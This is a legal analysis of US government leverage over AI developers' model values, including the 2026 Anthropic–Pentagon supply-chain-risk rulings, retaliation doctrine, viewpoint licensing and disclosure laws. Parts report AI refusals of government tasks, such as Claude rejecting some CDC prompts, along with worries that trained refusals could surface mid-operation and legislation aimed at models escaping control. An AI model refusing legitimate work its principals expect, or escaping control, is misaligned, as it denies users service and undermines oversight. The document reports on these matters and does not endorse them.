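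A challenge to a particular decision has a better chance. Quillmoor could argue that *Finley* tolerates vagueness only because losing a grant is a fairly mild consequence, whereas under the AI order a vendor must also pay to remove its model. Quillmoor would also have a procedural reason to focus on free speech. In *Thakur*, the judges kept the injunction based on the First Amendment claim but rejected a second injunction, for researchers who complained that the agencies had not explained their decisions. The judges considered that complaint essentially a contract dispute, which the trial court probably had no power to hear.

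### Four terms, from easiest to hardest to defend

Suppose the Army buys an assistant from Quillmoor under a contract that requires the assistant to avoid partisan positions. The Army is specifying how its own tool should behave, much as it might tell a contractor to keep campaign slogans out of a training manual. Quillmoor can still sell a partisan chatbot to everyone else. The requirement is probably lawful under *Rust*, even if "partisan" is somewhat vague.

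Uneven enforcement could still raise a First Amendment problem. If tests showed that Quillmoor's model leaned left and another vendor's leaned equally far right, and the Army dropped only Quillmoor's, Quillmoor could use *Thakur* to argue that the Army was punishing a viewpoint. The Army could answer that it may choose any viewpoint it likes for a chatbot its own staff use. No court has decided which side is right when the government is buying a chatbot.

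The law is less clear if the Army also requires Quillmoor to train its *base model* neutrally. The Army might have a good reason, since a slant in the base model could survive fine-tuning and appear in answers that nobody tested. If Quillmoor trained a base model only for the government, the requirement would be another product specification. If the public chatbot used the same base model, the Army would have to explain what the requirement added. If the government version had already passed every relevant test, the requirement would mostly affect other customers, and Quillmoor could compare it to the policy requirement in *Alliance for Open Society*. The Army could avoid most of this legal risk by testing the delivered version and letting Quillmoor decide how to make it pass.

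A contract term that barred a vendor from selling a "biased" model to anyone would almost certainly be unconstitutional, because it would control products the government had not bought. The Army could not avoid this problem by redefining its purchase as "neutral AI for the whole country", because the Supreme Court rejected that kind of redefinition in *Velazquez*.

Letting Quillmoor sell a slanted chatbot through a separate subsidiary would not help much either. The government offered the HIV/AIDS groups a similar arrangement in *Alliance for Open Society*, and the U.S. Supreme Court found it inadequate because a truly separate affiliate would not express the group's own views, and a closely linked one would make the group look hypocritical.

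Dropping Quillmoor because of its executives' opinions is the hardest action to defend, and an agency is unlikely to write such a condition into a contract. Suppose Quillmoor's chief executive publishes an article attacking the president's immigration policy, and the Army ends the contract four days later. Immigration is a matter of public concern, and the timing suggests a link. The Army would then need to show that it would have ended the contract anyway. It might succeed if Quillmoor had already ignored a written notice about slanted answers, but an official's email complaining about the article would hurt its case.

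If the Army could not show that, the court would weigh the two sides' interests under *Pickering*. The Army's interest would be weak, because an article about immigration does not affect how well an assistant drafts letters. The result could be different if the chief executive had publicly promised to make the Army's version mislead its users. The Army would then have a strong interest in ending the contract, because the statement was about the product it was buying.

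Judge Abelson's October opinion also supports Quillmoor. He wrote that penalising a contractor for speech outside its contract "may well be unconstitutional retaliation", and the government's lawyer acknowledged the point. In August 2026 another judge ruled that the government's ban on Anthropic was unlawful retaliation, although the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*.

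Quillmoor would have a weaker case if it had never sold anything to the government. Umbehr already had a contract, and the Supreme Court did not decide whether a first-time bidder has the same protection. A new bidder would also struggle to prove retaliation, because agencies reject most bids and can usually cite a rival's price or performance.

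## What did the courts decide when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic?

In 2026, two federal courts considered largely the same events and disagreed about why the government had acted. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled in August that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The D.C. Circuit ruled in September that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic's Claude models because the company had refused a contract term (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Neither court doubted that the Pentagon could simply stop buying Claude.

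The dispute concerned what the military may do with Claude, not whether Claude's answers favour one political side. It did not arise under Executive Order 14319, and OMB's memo exempts national security systems anyway. President Trump called Anthropic "woke", but Judge Lin's ruling never mentions the order. The cases matter for purchasing conditions because they show what the government may do to an AI developer that refuses its terms.

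### From contract to exclusion

The two sides agreed on most of the facts Judge Lin set out. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military users was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

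In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

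In January 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on such uses, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract allow "any lawful use". On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said he would declare the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

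The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, section 3252 and section 4713.

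Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that it needed two because challenges to a section 4713 designation go straight to the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court that generally cannot hear a company's other claims first. On 26 March, Judge Lin blocked the measures challenged in her court while the case continued. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during an active conflict.

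### The test for retaliation

The First Amendment bars officials from punishing protected speech, even by means of a decision they could lawfully have made for another reason. The D.C. Circuit's opinion, excerpted by Reason, requires a company to prove three things:

1. the First Amendment protects what the company said
2. officials treated the company significantly worse (a "materially adverse action")
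3. they did so because of what it had said

Judge Lin applied a similar version, but one that divides the burden of proof, as the test in Umbehr's case does. Once the company shows that its speech was a "substantial motivating factor", the government must show that it would have taken the same action without that speech, not just that it could have.

The government argued in California that the case involved no protected speech because all of Anthropic's statements were connected to a contract negotiation. Judge Lin disagreed, relying partly on *Janus* (2018), in which the U.S. Supreme Court treated a union's bargaining over public spending as speech on a matter of great public concern. Anthropic's statements likewise went beyond its own contract to the question of how far a government should use advanced AI. The D.C. Circuit also accepted that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy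 and that excluding Claude was a materially adverse action, but the two courts disagreed about whether the advocacy caused the exclusion.

### Why Judge Lin found retaliation

Judge Lin began with what officials had written. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". The only analysis supporting the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic began engaging in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

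The government replied that it had acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term, and would have assessed the same risk if the company had refused without speaking publicly. It also pointed out that it had kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements, which would be odd if those statements were the reason for its action.

Judge Lin rejected this explanation for several reasons. The Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for years without calling Anthropic untrustworthy. In the lawsuit, it also claimed to fear that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of the contract, so the company could not have avoided the designation by accepting the term on 27 February. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing that "we are very close here". Lin concluded that officials had been negotiating in private while preparing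 to punish Anthropic publicly.

She then held that the *Pickering* test, which gives the government some deference as a customer, did not apply because the government had used its sovereign power instead of its power as a buyer. It had permanently barred Anthropic from working for any federal agency. It had also told private companies to stop dealing with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military, and had publicly made an example of the company in a way that would deter others. The government's lawyer conceded that the test covers only decisions about keeping or ending a contract.

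Judge Lin added that Anthropic would also win under *Pickering*, because distrust of one supplier could not justify a ban in agencies with no national security role, let alone a boycott by third parties. The government conceded that no statute authorised the boycott and argued only that Hegseth's post had no legal effect.

Judge Lin sided with the government on one point that matters for other purchasing orders. She found that Anthropic had not proved its claim that the president lacked authority to tell agencies to stop using its products. Her ruling also did not require anyone to buy Claude, and the Pentagon remained free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

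### Why the D.C. Circuit did not

Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. They noted in the opinion excerpted by Reason that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon included it in the $200 million contract and tried to expand the relationship. Talks continued after Amodei's essay in January, and the Pentagon acted only when Anthropic gave its final refusal.

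The majority gave little weight to Hegseth's language, because such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an executive action is lawful. It noted that he also complained about the refused term in his post. In the majority's view, the dispute was basically about a contract, and the First Amendment did not require the Pentagon to keep a supplier it considered a security risk.

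Each court drew a reasonable inference from the years before 2026, but the record of those years can't show whether the government acted because of Anthropic's restrictions or its advocacy, since the Pentagon had tolerated both. Then the Pentagon demanded a new term, and Anthropic refused in public. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei both refused the term and criticized the government, so the government's reaction the next day fits either explanation.

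Michael's memo suggests mixed motives, because in it he complained about both Anthropic's contract terms and its conduct in the press. When motives are mixed, the result may depend on who has the burden of proof. Judge Lin put it on the government, which had to show that the refusal alone would have led to the same measures.

The courts also reviewed different measures. Judge Lin reviewed the president's order, the boycott and the section 3252 designation. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the section 4713 designation, which removes Claude from Pentagon systems and from contractors' Pentagon work. A refused contract term explains that exclusion quite well, but not why a company that supplies boots to the Army should stop using Claude to answer its private customers. The rulings still conflict, however, because Judge Lin also found that the narrower section 3252 designation was retaliatory.

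The courts also disagreed about fair procedure. Judge Lin held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted, because officials could have learned that some of their technical fears were mistaken. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic (2026) noted that it did not receive the determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March. The D.C. Circuit held that a chance to object afterwards was enough, given the government's need to act quickly.

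### Two statutes about sabotage

Congress wrote section 3252 for the Pentagon's national security systems. An article in Lawfare traces it to an attack in which a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified networks. Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two definitions of a supply chain risk look alike, but they differ in ways that decided the cases:

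| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | the same first two acts, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes | No, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

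Judge Lin read section 3252 as covering secret, hostile acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and insisted on them in a negotiation, so it was not acting as an adversary. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with her conclusion about that statute, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that section 4713 depends on what a supplier does to a product, not on why.

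The majority then held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks, as Anthropic does, counts as manipulating its design and operation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would do the same to functions the military needed.

The government is understandably concerned that a trained refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances might escape testing and then appear during an operation, because officials cannot read a model's values from its weights. Michael's memo described such a model as a "black box controlled by a hostile party". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, makes a similar argument against Judge Lin's ruling. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and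 decline its business, but argues that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital AI supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic answered with undisputed evidence that it could not see, alter or shut down a model already running on Pentagon systems, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before using it. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. It also conceded to Judge Lin that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, so distrust of the company was the only reason left to single it out.

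The D.C. Circuit considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and might supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court also cited times Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems. One known refusal occurred in 2025, when Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version.

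Both statutes allow a designation only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government could simply decline to buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude. It also doubted that the label did much extra harm, since Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion. Judge Lin, who considered the section 3252 designation, found no sign that officials had examined any alternative.

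### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone, so she did not address the free speech claim. Under a common rule of interpretation, a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things like those already listed. Since "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", she read it as limited to deliberate subversion or deception. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked.

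The majority read "manipulate" in its broad ordinary sense, which includes to "arrange, operate, or control". By that definition every AI developer manipulates its product, because training arranges how a model behaves. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words pointed to different threats. National Law Review gives two examples of commercial abilities that might now count as supply chain risks. A software company can cut off a customer that stops paying, and an app developer can send out updates.

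The same reasoning could apply to political values. If Quillmoor trained its model to favour free trade, an official could argue that Quillmoor had "manipulated" how the model works. The official would still have to find that excluding Quillmoor was necessary for national security. That finding might be plausible for a tool that analyses trade sanctions, but hardly for one that drafts routine letters.

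### Is a trained restriction speech?

Neither court decided whether the limits a company trains into a model are protected speech. Both found protected speech in Anthropic's statements about Claude's limits, so they did not have to consider the limits themselves.

Civil liberties groups argue that the First Amendment protects the restrictions too. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and two other groups supported Anthropic in California in *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). By this argument, a developer that trains a model to refuse a request is deciding what the model will write, much as a publisher decides which books to print, and that decision expresses the developer's view of what is right. A government that punishes the developer for refusing to change that decision is therefore punishing speech, or forcing the developer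 to produce speech it objects to.

If courts accepted this argument, they would have trouble separating a refused contract term from protected speech the way the D.C. Circuit did. Refusing to retrain Claude would itself be protected, so Anthropic would not have to prove that an essay or an interview had angered anyone.

The argument is more persuasive for some restrictions than for others. Training a model not to write propaganda closely resembles an editor's decision, but training it not to guide a drone to a target is more like fitting a safety catch to a machine. If that is speech, so is much of product design. The dispute is also an awkward test case because the courts described the restrictions differently. Judge Lin described the two limits on military use as purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement, whereas the D.C. Circuit relied on Anthropic's admission that it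 builds restrictions into Claude. Even if a restriction is protected speech, the Pentagon does not have to buy a model that contains it, so the protection would matter mainly when the government did more than decline to buy.

Judge Lin also left open Anthropic's claim of viewpoint discrimination, having already ruled for the company on retaliation. A ruling on that claim would have been more relevant to Executive Order 14319. A retaliation case depends heavily on why officials acted, and a well-drafted neutrality term may give no sign of hostility to anyone. In a viewpoint case, the court would decide whether the government may treat a supplier worse because of its position, even if officials are not hostile to it.

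### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its main objection, quoted in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, is that the panel turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the petition also argues that the panel ignored straightforward evidence of retaliation and departed from the court's own precedents on fair procedure.

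The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). This argument is hard to reconcile with the panel's reading of "manipulate", which could affect most software suppliers. CCIA, a trade group, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain about what counts as a risk. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

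In California, Judge Lin's ruling led to a permanent injunction. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, published on 12 October, reports no further action in that case. The government still had time to appeal at that point, since it normally has 60 days after a judgment. It had earlier appealed the temporary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision.

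### What may a buyer do to a supplier that refuses?

Suppose the Army requires every bidder to promise a politically neutral model, and Quillmoor publicly refuses. If the Army buys from someone else, it has a strong defence under either ruling. The D.C. Circuit would probably conclude that the Army passed over Quillmoor because it refused the term, and Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. Quillmoor's best evidence would be that the Army had waived the same term for a company that criticised it less.

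The Army would have a weaker legal case if it also barred its contractors from using Quillmoor's model in their Army work. It would need a statute such as section 4713 and a security reason for invoking it. If it told contractors to stop doing business with Quillmoor altogether, it would repeat the part of Hegseth's announcement for which the government could find no legal authority.

A supplier can lose private customers even when its exclusion is lawful. The standard clause that enforces section 4713 bars contractors from using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". It is unclear whether that covers an accounting tool that only indirectly supports the work, so National Law Review expects some contractors to remove Anthropic's products entirely. Before Judge Lin blocked the measures in March, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts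 about working with it. The company estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of its $200 million Pentagon agreement. A developer deciding whether to refuse a neutrality term may worry more about losing other business than about losing the government contract.

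## Could the United States license models for their viewpoint?

The United States almost certainly could not license models for their viewpoint. A federal or state law requiring officials to approve a model's values before public release would license speech in advance and choose between viewpoints, and US courts are very hostile to both. A licence based on dangerous capabilities would be much easier to defend. Officials can also influence developers through disclosure laws, investigations and private requests, the last of which are especially hard to challenge in court.

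### Is a model's output speech?

The Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment protects what a language model writes. Its most relevant ruling is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), on Florida and Texas laws that limited the ability of large social media platforms to remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own content rules, even though other people wrote the posts and software does the sorting.

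The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2026) relies on this reasoning in its brief supporting Anthropic, but *Moody* supports the argument only in part. The majority did not address feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a company lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful.

Quillmoor would therefore have a stronger claim to protection for views it deliberately trained into its model than for views the model picked up from its training data. If Congress extended the executive order's rule against intentionally encoded judgments to every model sold to the public, it would restrict the developers' choices that most resemble a publisher's.

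Lower courts have mostly avoided deciding whether AI output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with one of its characters. The judge was "not prepared" at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech (Lyons, 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*). But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output (Akin, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*). The case then settled.

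The next ruling may come from Florida, where a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In late November 2026, OpenAI was asking the court to dismiss several amended suits over the shooting (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

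Scholars disagree too. Lyons argues that many outputs are protected, and Barthold's *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) argues that AI output is speech, not conduct. By contrast, Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) treats weights mainly as instructions for machines. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* also questions whether outputs are protected, because developers build models to produce countless statements that nobody at the company believes. For example, ChatGPT might name Paul as the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagreed.

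The Beatles example is persuasive for opinions that no one chose, but not for a political stance that Quillmoor's staff wrote into its training examples. The mother in *Garcia* cited a precedent about a talking cat named Blackie. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* quotes the judges' remark that Blackie was not a person and so had no free speech rights. A chatbot has no free speech rights either, but its developer and users do.

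Users' rights could be enough to defeat a viewpoint licence. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The foreign publishers' rights did not matter, because the law burdened the readers. EFF, the digital rights group, warns that without any protection for outputs, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. The Lawfare article doubts that most output is human expression, but also argues that courts should strike down such a ban. A viewpoint licence would therefore probably fail whether or not outputs are protected in general.

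### Approval before publication

A prior restraint stops speech before publication, instead of punishing it afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), a state court had shut down a newspaper that accused local officials of protecting gangsters. Its publisher could resume publishing only if he convinced a judge that the new content was acceptable. The Supreme Court called this the essence of censorship, although it allowed narrow exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from revealing when troop ships would sail in wartime.

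*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) sets out the procedure a censor must follow where the law allows censorship at all. Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board before showing them. Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it, and he won his case even though, as the state admitted, the board would have approved the film. The Court held that the censor must either issue a licence or go to court within a short, fixed period, that a judge must then decide promptly, and that the censor must prove the film is unprotected.

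*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988) concerned an Ohio city that let its mayor decide which newspapers could put vending racks on public pavements, with almost no standards to guide him. The Supreme Court objected that a newspaper might soften its coverage to keep the mayor's favour, and that nobody could prove it had done so. The Court let the Plain Dealer challenge the ordinance without first applying for a permit.

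Suppose Congress copied China's filing system and replaced the core socialist values with an official list of American ones. The procedure would fail on nearly every point:

| US requirement | Chinese-style filing |
|---|---|
| Definite standards | Numerical pass marks, but for vague categories such as harm to the nation's image |
| A short, fixed deadline | Two months on average in Beijing, with repeated rounds of changes possible |
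| Prompt court review | No appeal in the Interim Measures |
| Burden of proof on the government | The company must show that its model passes |
| No preference between viewpoints | Protects the socialist system from attack |

Under *Lakewood*, Quillmoor could probably sue as soon as the law applied to it, without submitting a model and waiting for a refusal.

Congress could fix the procedure, for example by giving officials ten days to decide and then making them persuade a judge that the model should stay off the market. But it could not remove the preference for official values without defeating the licence's purpose. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on registering "disparaging" trademarks because giving offence is a viewpoint. Quillmoor's case would be stronger, because it could not sell its model at all without a licence, while the musician who sued in *Tam*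 could have kept using his band's name without registration.

### Licensing neutrality or truth

An American licence would more likely require neutrality than loyalty to a party. Congress might, for example, apply the Unbiased AI Principles to every chatbot offered to the public. *Moody* is a serious obstacle to this. Texas defended its law as a way to stop platforms from suppressing conservative views, and the majority replied that a state may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance. A rule requiring Quillmoor to argue both sides of free trade would also aim to impose ideological balance.

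The government's best counterexample is broadcasting. Radio and television stations need a federal licence, and in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969) the Supreme Court upheld a rule requiring them to cover controversial issues fairly. The Court reasoned that radio frequencies were scarce, so the government had to choose who could broadcast. Chatbots don't need a radio frequency, and in 1997 the Court refused to extend that reasoning to the internet.

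Broadcasting also shows how officials can use a vague licensing standard. Brookings accuses the head of the Federal Communications Commission of exploiting the undefined "public interest" test while reviewing a merger involving CBS, which President Trump was suing for $20 billion.

Requiring models to be truthful would not make the licence constitutional either. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, partly because the government has no general power to punish falsehood. The government can punish fraud and defamation, but those laws apply to particular statements that cause particular harm. A licensing office would instead have to judge a model's answers on thousands of disputed subjects before anyone had asked about them.

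### Licences for dangerous capabilities

If a licence depended on whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, the government would be objecting to what the model enables, regardless of the political views it expresses. The Lawfare article compares this to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. Courts usually apply a less demanding test, intermediate scrutiny, to such rules. The rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and must not restrict much more speech than necessary.

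The Supreme Court's TikTok ruling of January 2025 supports this approach. The Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. It assumed the First Amendment applied, but accepted that Congress wanted to protect Americans' data regardless of what opinions appeared on the app.

The distinction between capability and speech is harder to draw for a language model, because any help it gives in building a weapon takes the form of text. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court applied a demanding test to a law that barred people from giving expert advice to terrorist groups, and upheld the law. FIRE cites the case to show that national security does not lower the standard, but the ruling also shows that the government can sometimes meet it.

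In 2026 Congress considered several ways to stop dangerous models:

| Proposal | Who could stop a model? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Energy Department, through compulsory testing before release | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | In a House committee |
| Senate draft | The government, with a challenge in federal court | Talks stalled in September |
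| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Under revision |

Only the first is close to market-wide licensing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers would have to take part in federal tests to release their most powerful models. The tests would cover "adverse AI incidents", a term that includes serious erosions of civil liberties as well as weapons and loss of control. An official's political views could more easily influence an assessment of civil liberties than a count of deaths.

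The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, is much more specific. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the trigger is an imminent risk that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must contribute by helping with certain weapons, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. This definition would not allow an official to block Quillmoor's model for favouring free trade.

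Developers would still decide for themselves when to release a model, which Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, considers a weakness. The bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require a large developer to file a statement before deploying a frontier model. But the statement would cover only matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so a developer could meet the requirement whatever values its model had.

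The emergency procedure is less protective than the *Freedman* standard. Suppose the secretary served Quillmoor with a provisional order on 1 March. Quillmoor would have until 11 March to request a hearing and might wait until 10 April for a decision. The provisional order would expire by 15 April, but the secretary could replace it with a 90-day final order. Unless an exception applied, no court could review the case until the secretary issued the final order. The secretary would have to justify the order at the department's own hearing, but in court Quillmoor would have to show that it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

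That delay might be acceptable for a dangerous machine, but hardly for a book. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that *Freedman*'s full procedure does not apply to permits issued without regard to content, such as those for large events in a park. Whether it applies to a capability rule depends largely on whether judges see that rule as content-neutral too. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, suggests avoiding this uncertainty by building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights are speech.

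Anthropic's draft bill is closer to *Freedman* on this point, because officials would have to ask a judge to suspend a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports similar thresholds for deaths and damage. In Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs promises changes to the part that overrides state laws.

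The Senate draft is harder to assess. When *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described it in September, nobody had published a text and negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, Crowell & Moring (2026) finds bipartisan support for compulsory safety rules but expects divided government to make their timing uncertain.

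### Making developers disclose

A government can also require every developer to publish information, without approving or blocking any models. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court set a fairly lenient test for requiring disclosure of commercial facts. A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and the Court held that Ohio could require him to add that they might still owe court costs. Such a requirement is lawful if the information is factual and uncontroversial, and if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not too burdensome.

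A California law required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because companies would have to state opinions on contested political questions. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce them.

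xAI is now testing the same limits for language models. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish information about their training data, including whether they use synthetic data. In *X.AI v. Bonta*, a federal judge ruled in March 2026 that the law was probably constitutional. In the excerpt published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judge reasons that the disclosures help people decide whether to use a model, which makes them commercial speech. The ruling also rejects xAI's argument that the law steers models towards particular viewpoints.

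xAI appealed. At a hearing on 18 November, the Ninth Circuit's judges seemed sceptical of its case, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The same court had recently let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations, but temporarily blocked reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, as Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* explains. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers AI transparency laws viable but finds the doctrine increasingly unpredictable. Congress could also end the dispute by overriding AB 2013. A wider draft by the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would do that, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

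Under these rulings, a state could probably require Quillmoor to list its training data sources, but not to explain its position on election misinformation. A compulsory bias score would be harder to classify. The score is a number, but somebody has to choose the questions, and the Washington Post's test showed how much that choice can change the result.

Disclosure is a weak way to control a model's values because a company can publish an unpopular fact and change nothing. It has more effect if officials use the information to decide which companies to investigate.

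### Attorneys general and the December order

State attorneys general can investigate companies under consumer protection laws. In 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent letters about chatbots' rankings of Trump, in which he accused the chatbots of appearing to "disregard objective historical facts", according to Brookings. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, so it would be very hard to prosecute as a deceptive statement of fact. Bailey left office that September, and his letters do not appear to have led to a lawsuit.

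An attorney general would have a better case if Quillmoor advertised its chatbot as politically neutral after secretly training it to favour one party, because the state would then be enforcing the company's own promise.

Even a weak investigation can be expensive, since a company may have to hand over thousands of documents. Courts sometimes intervene early, as in 2025, when the D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking the Texas attorney general's demand for records from Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, because the demand was probably retaliation for its reporting.

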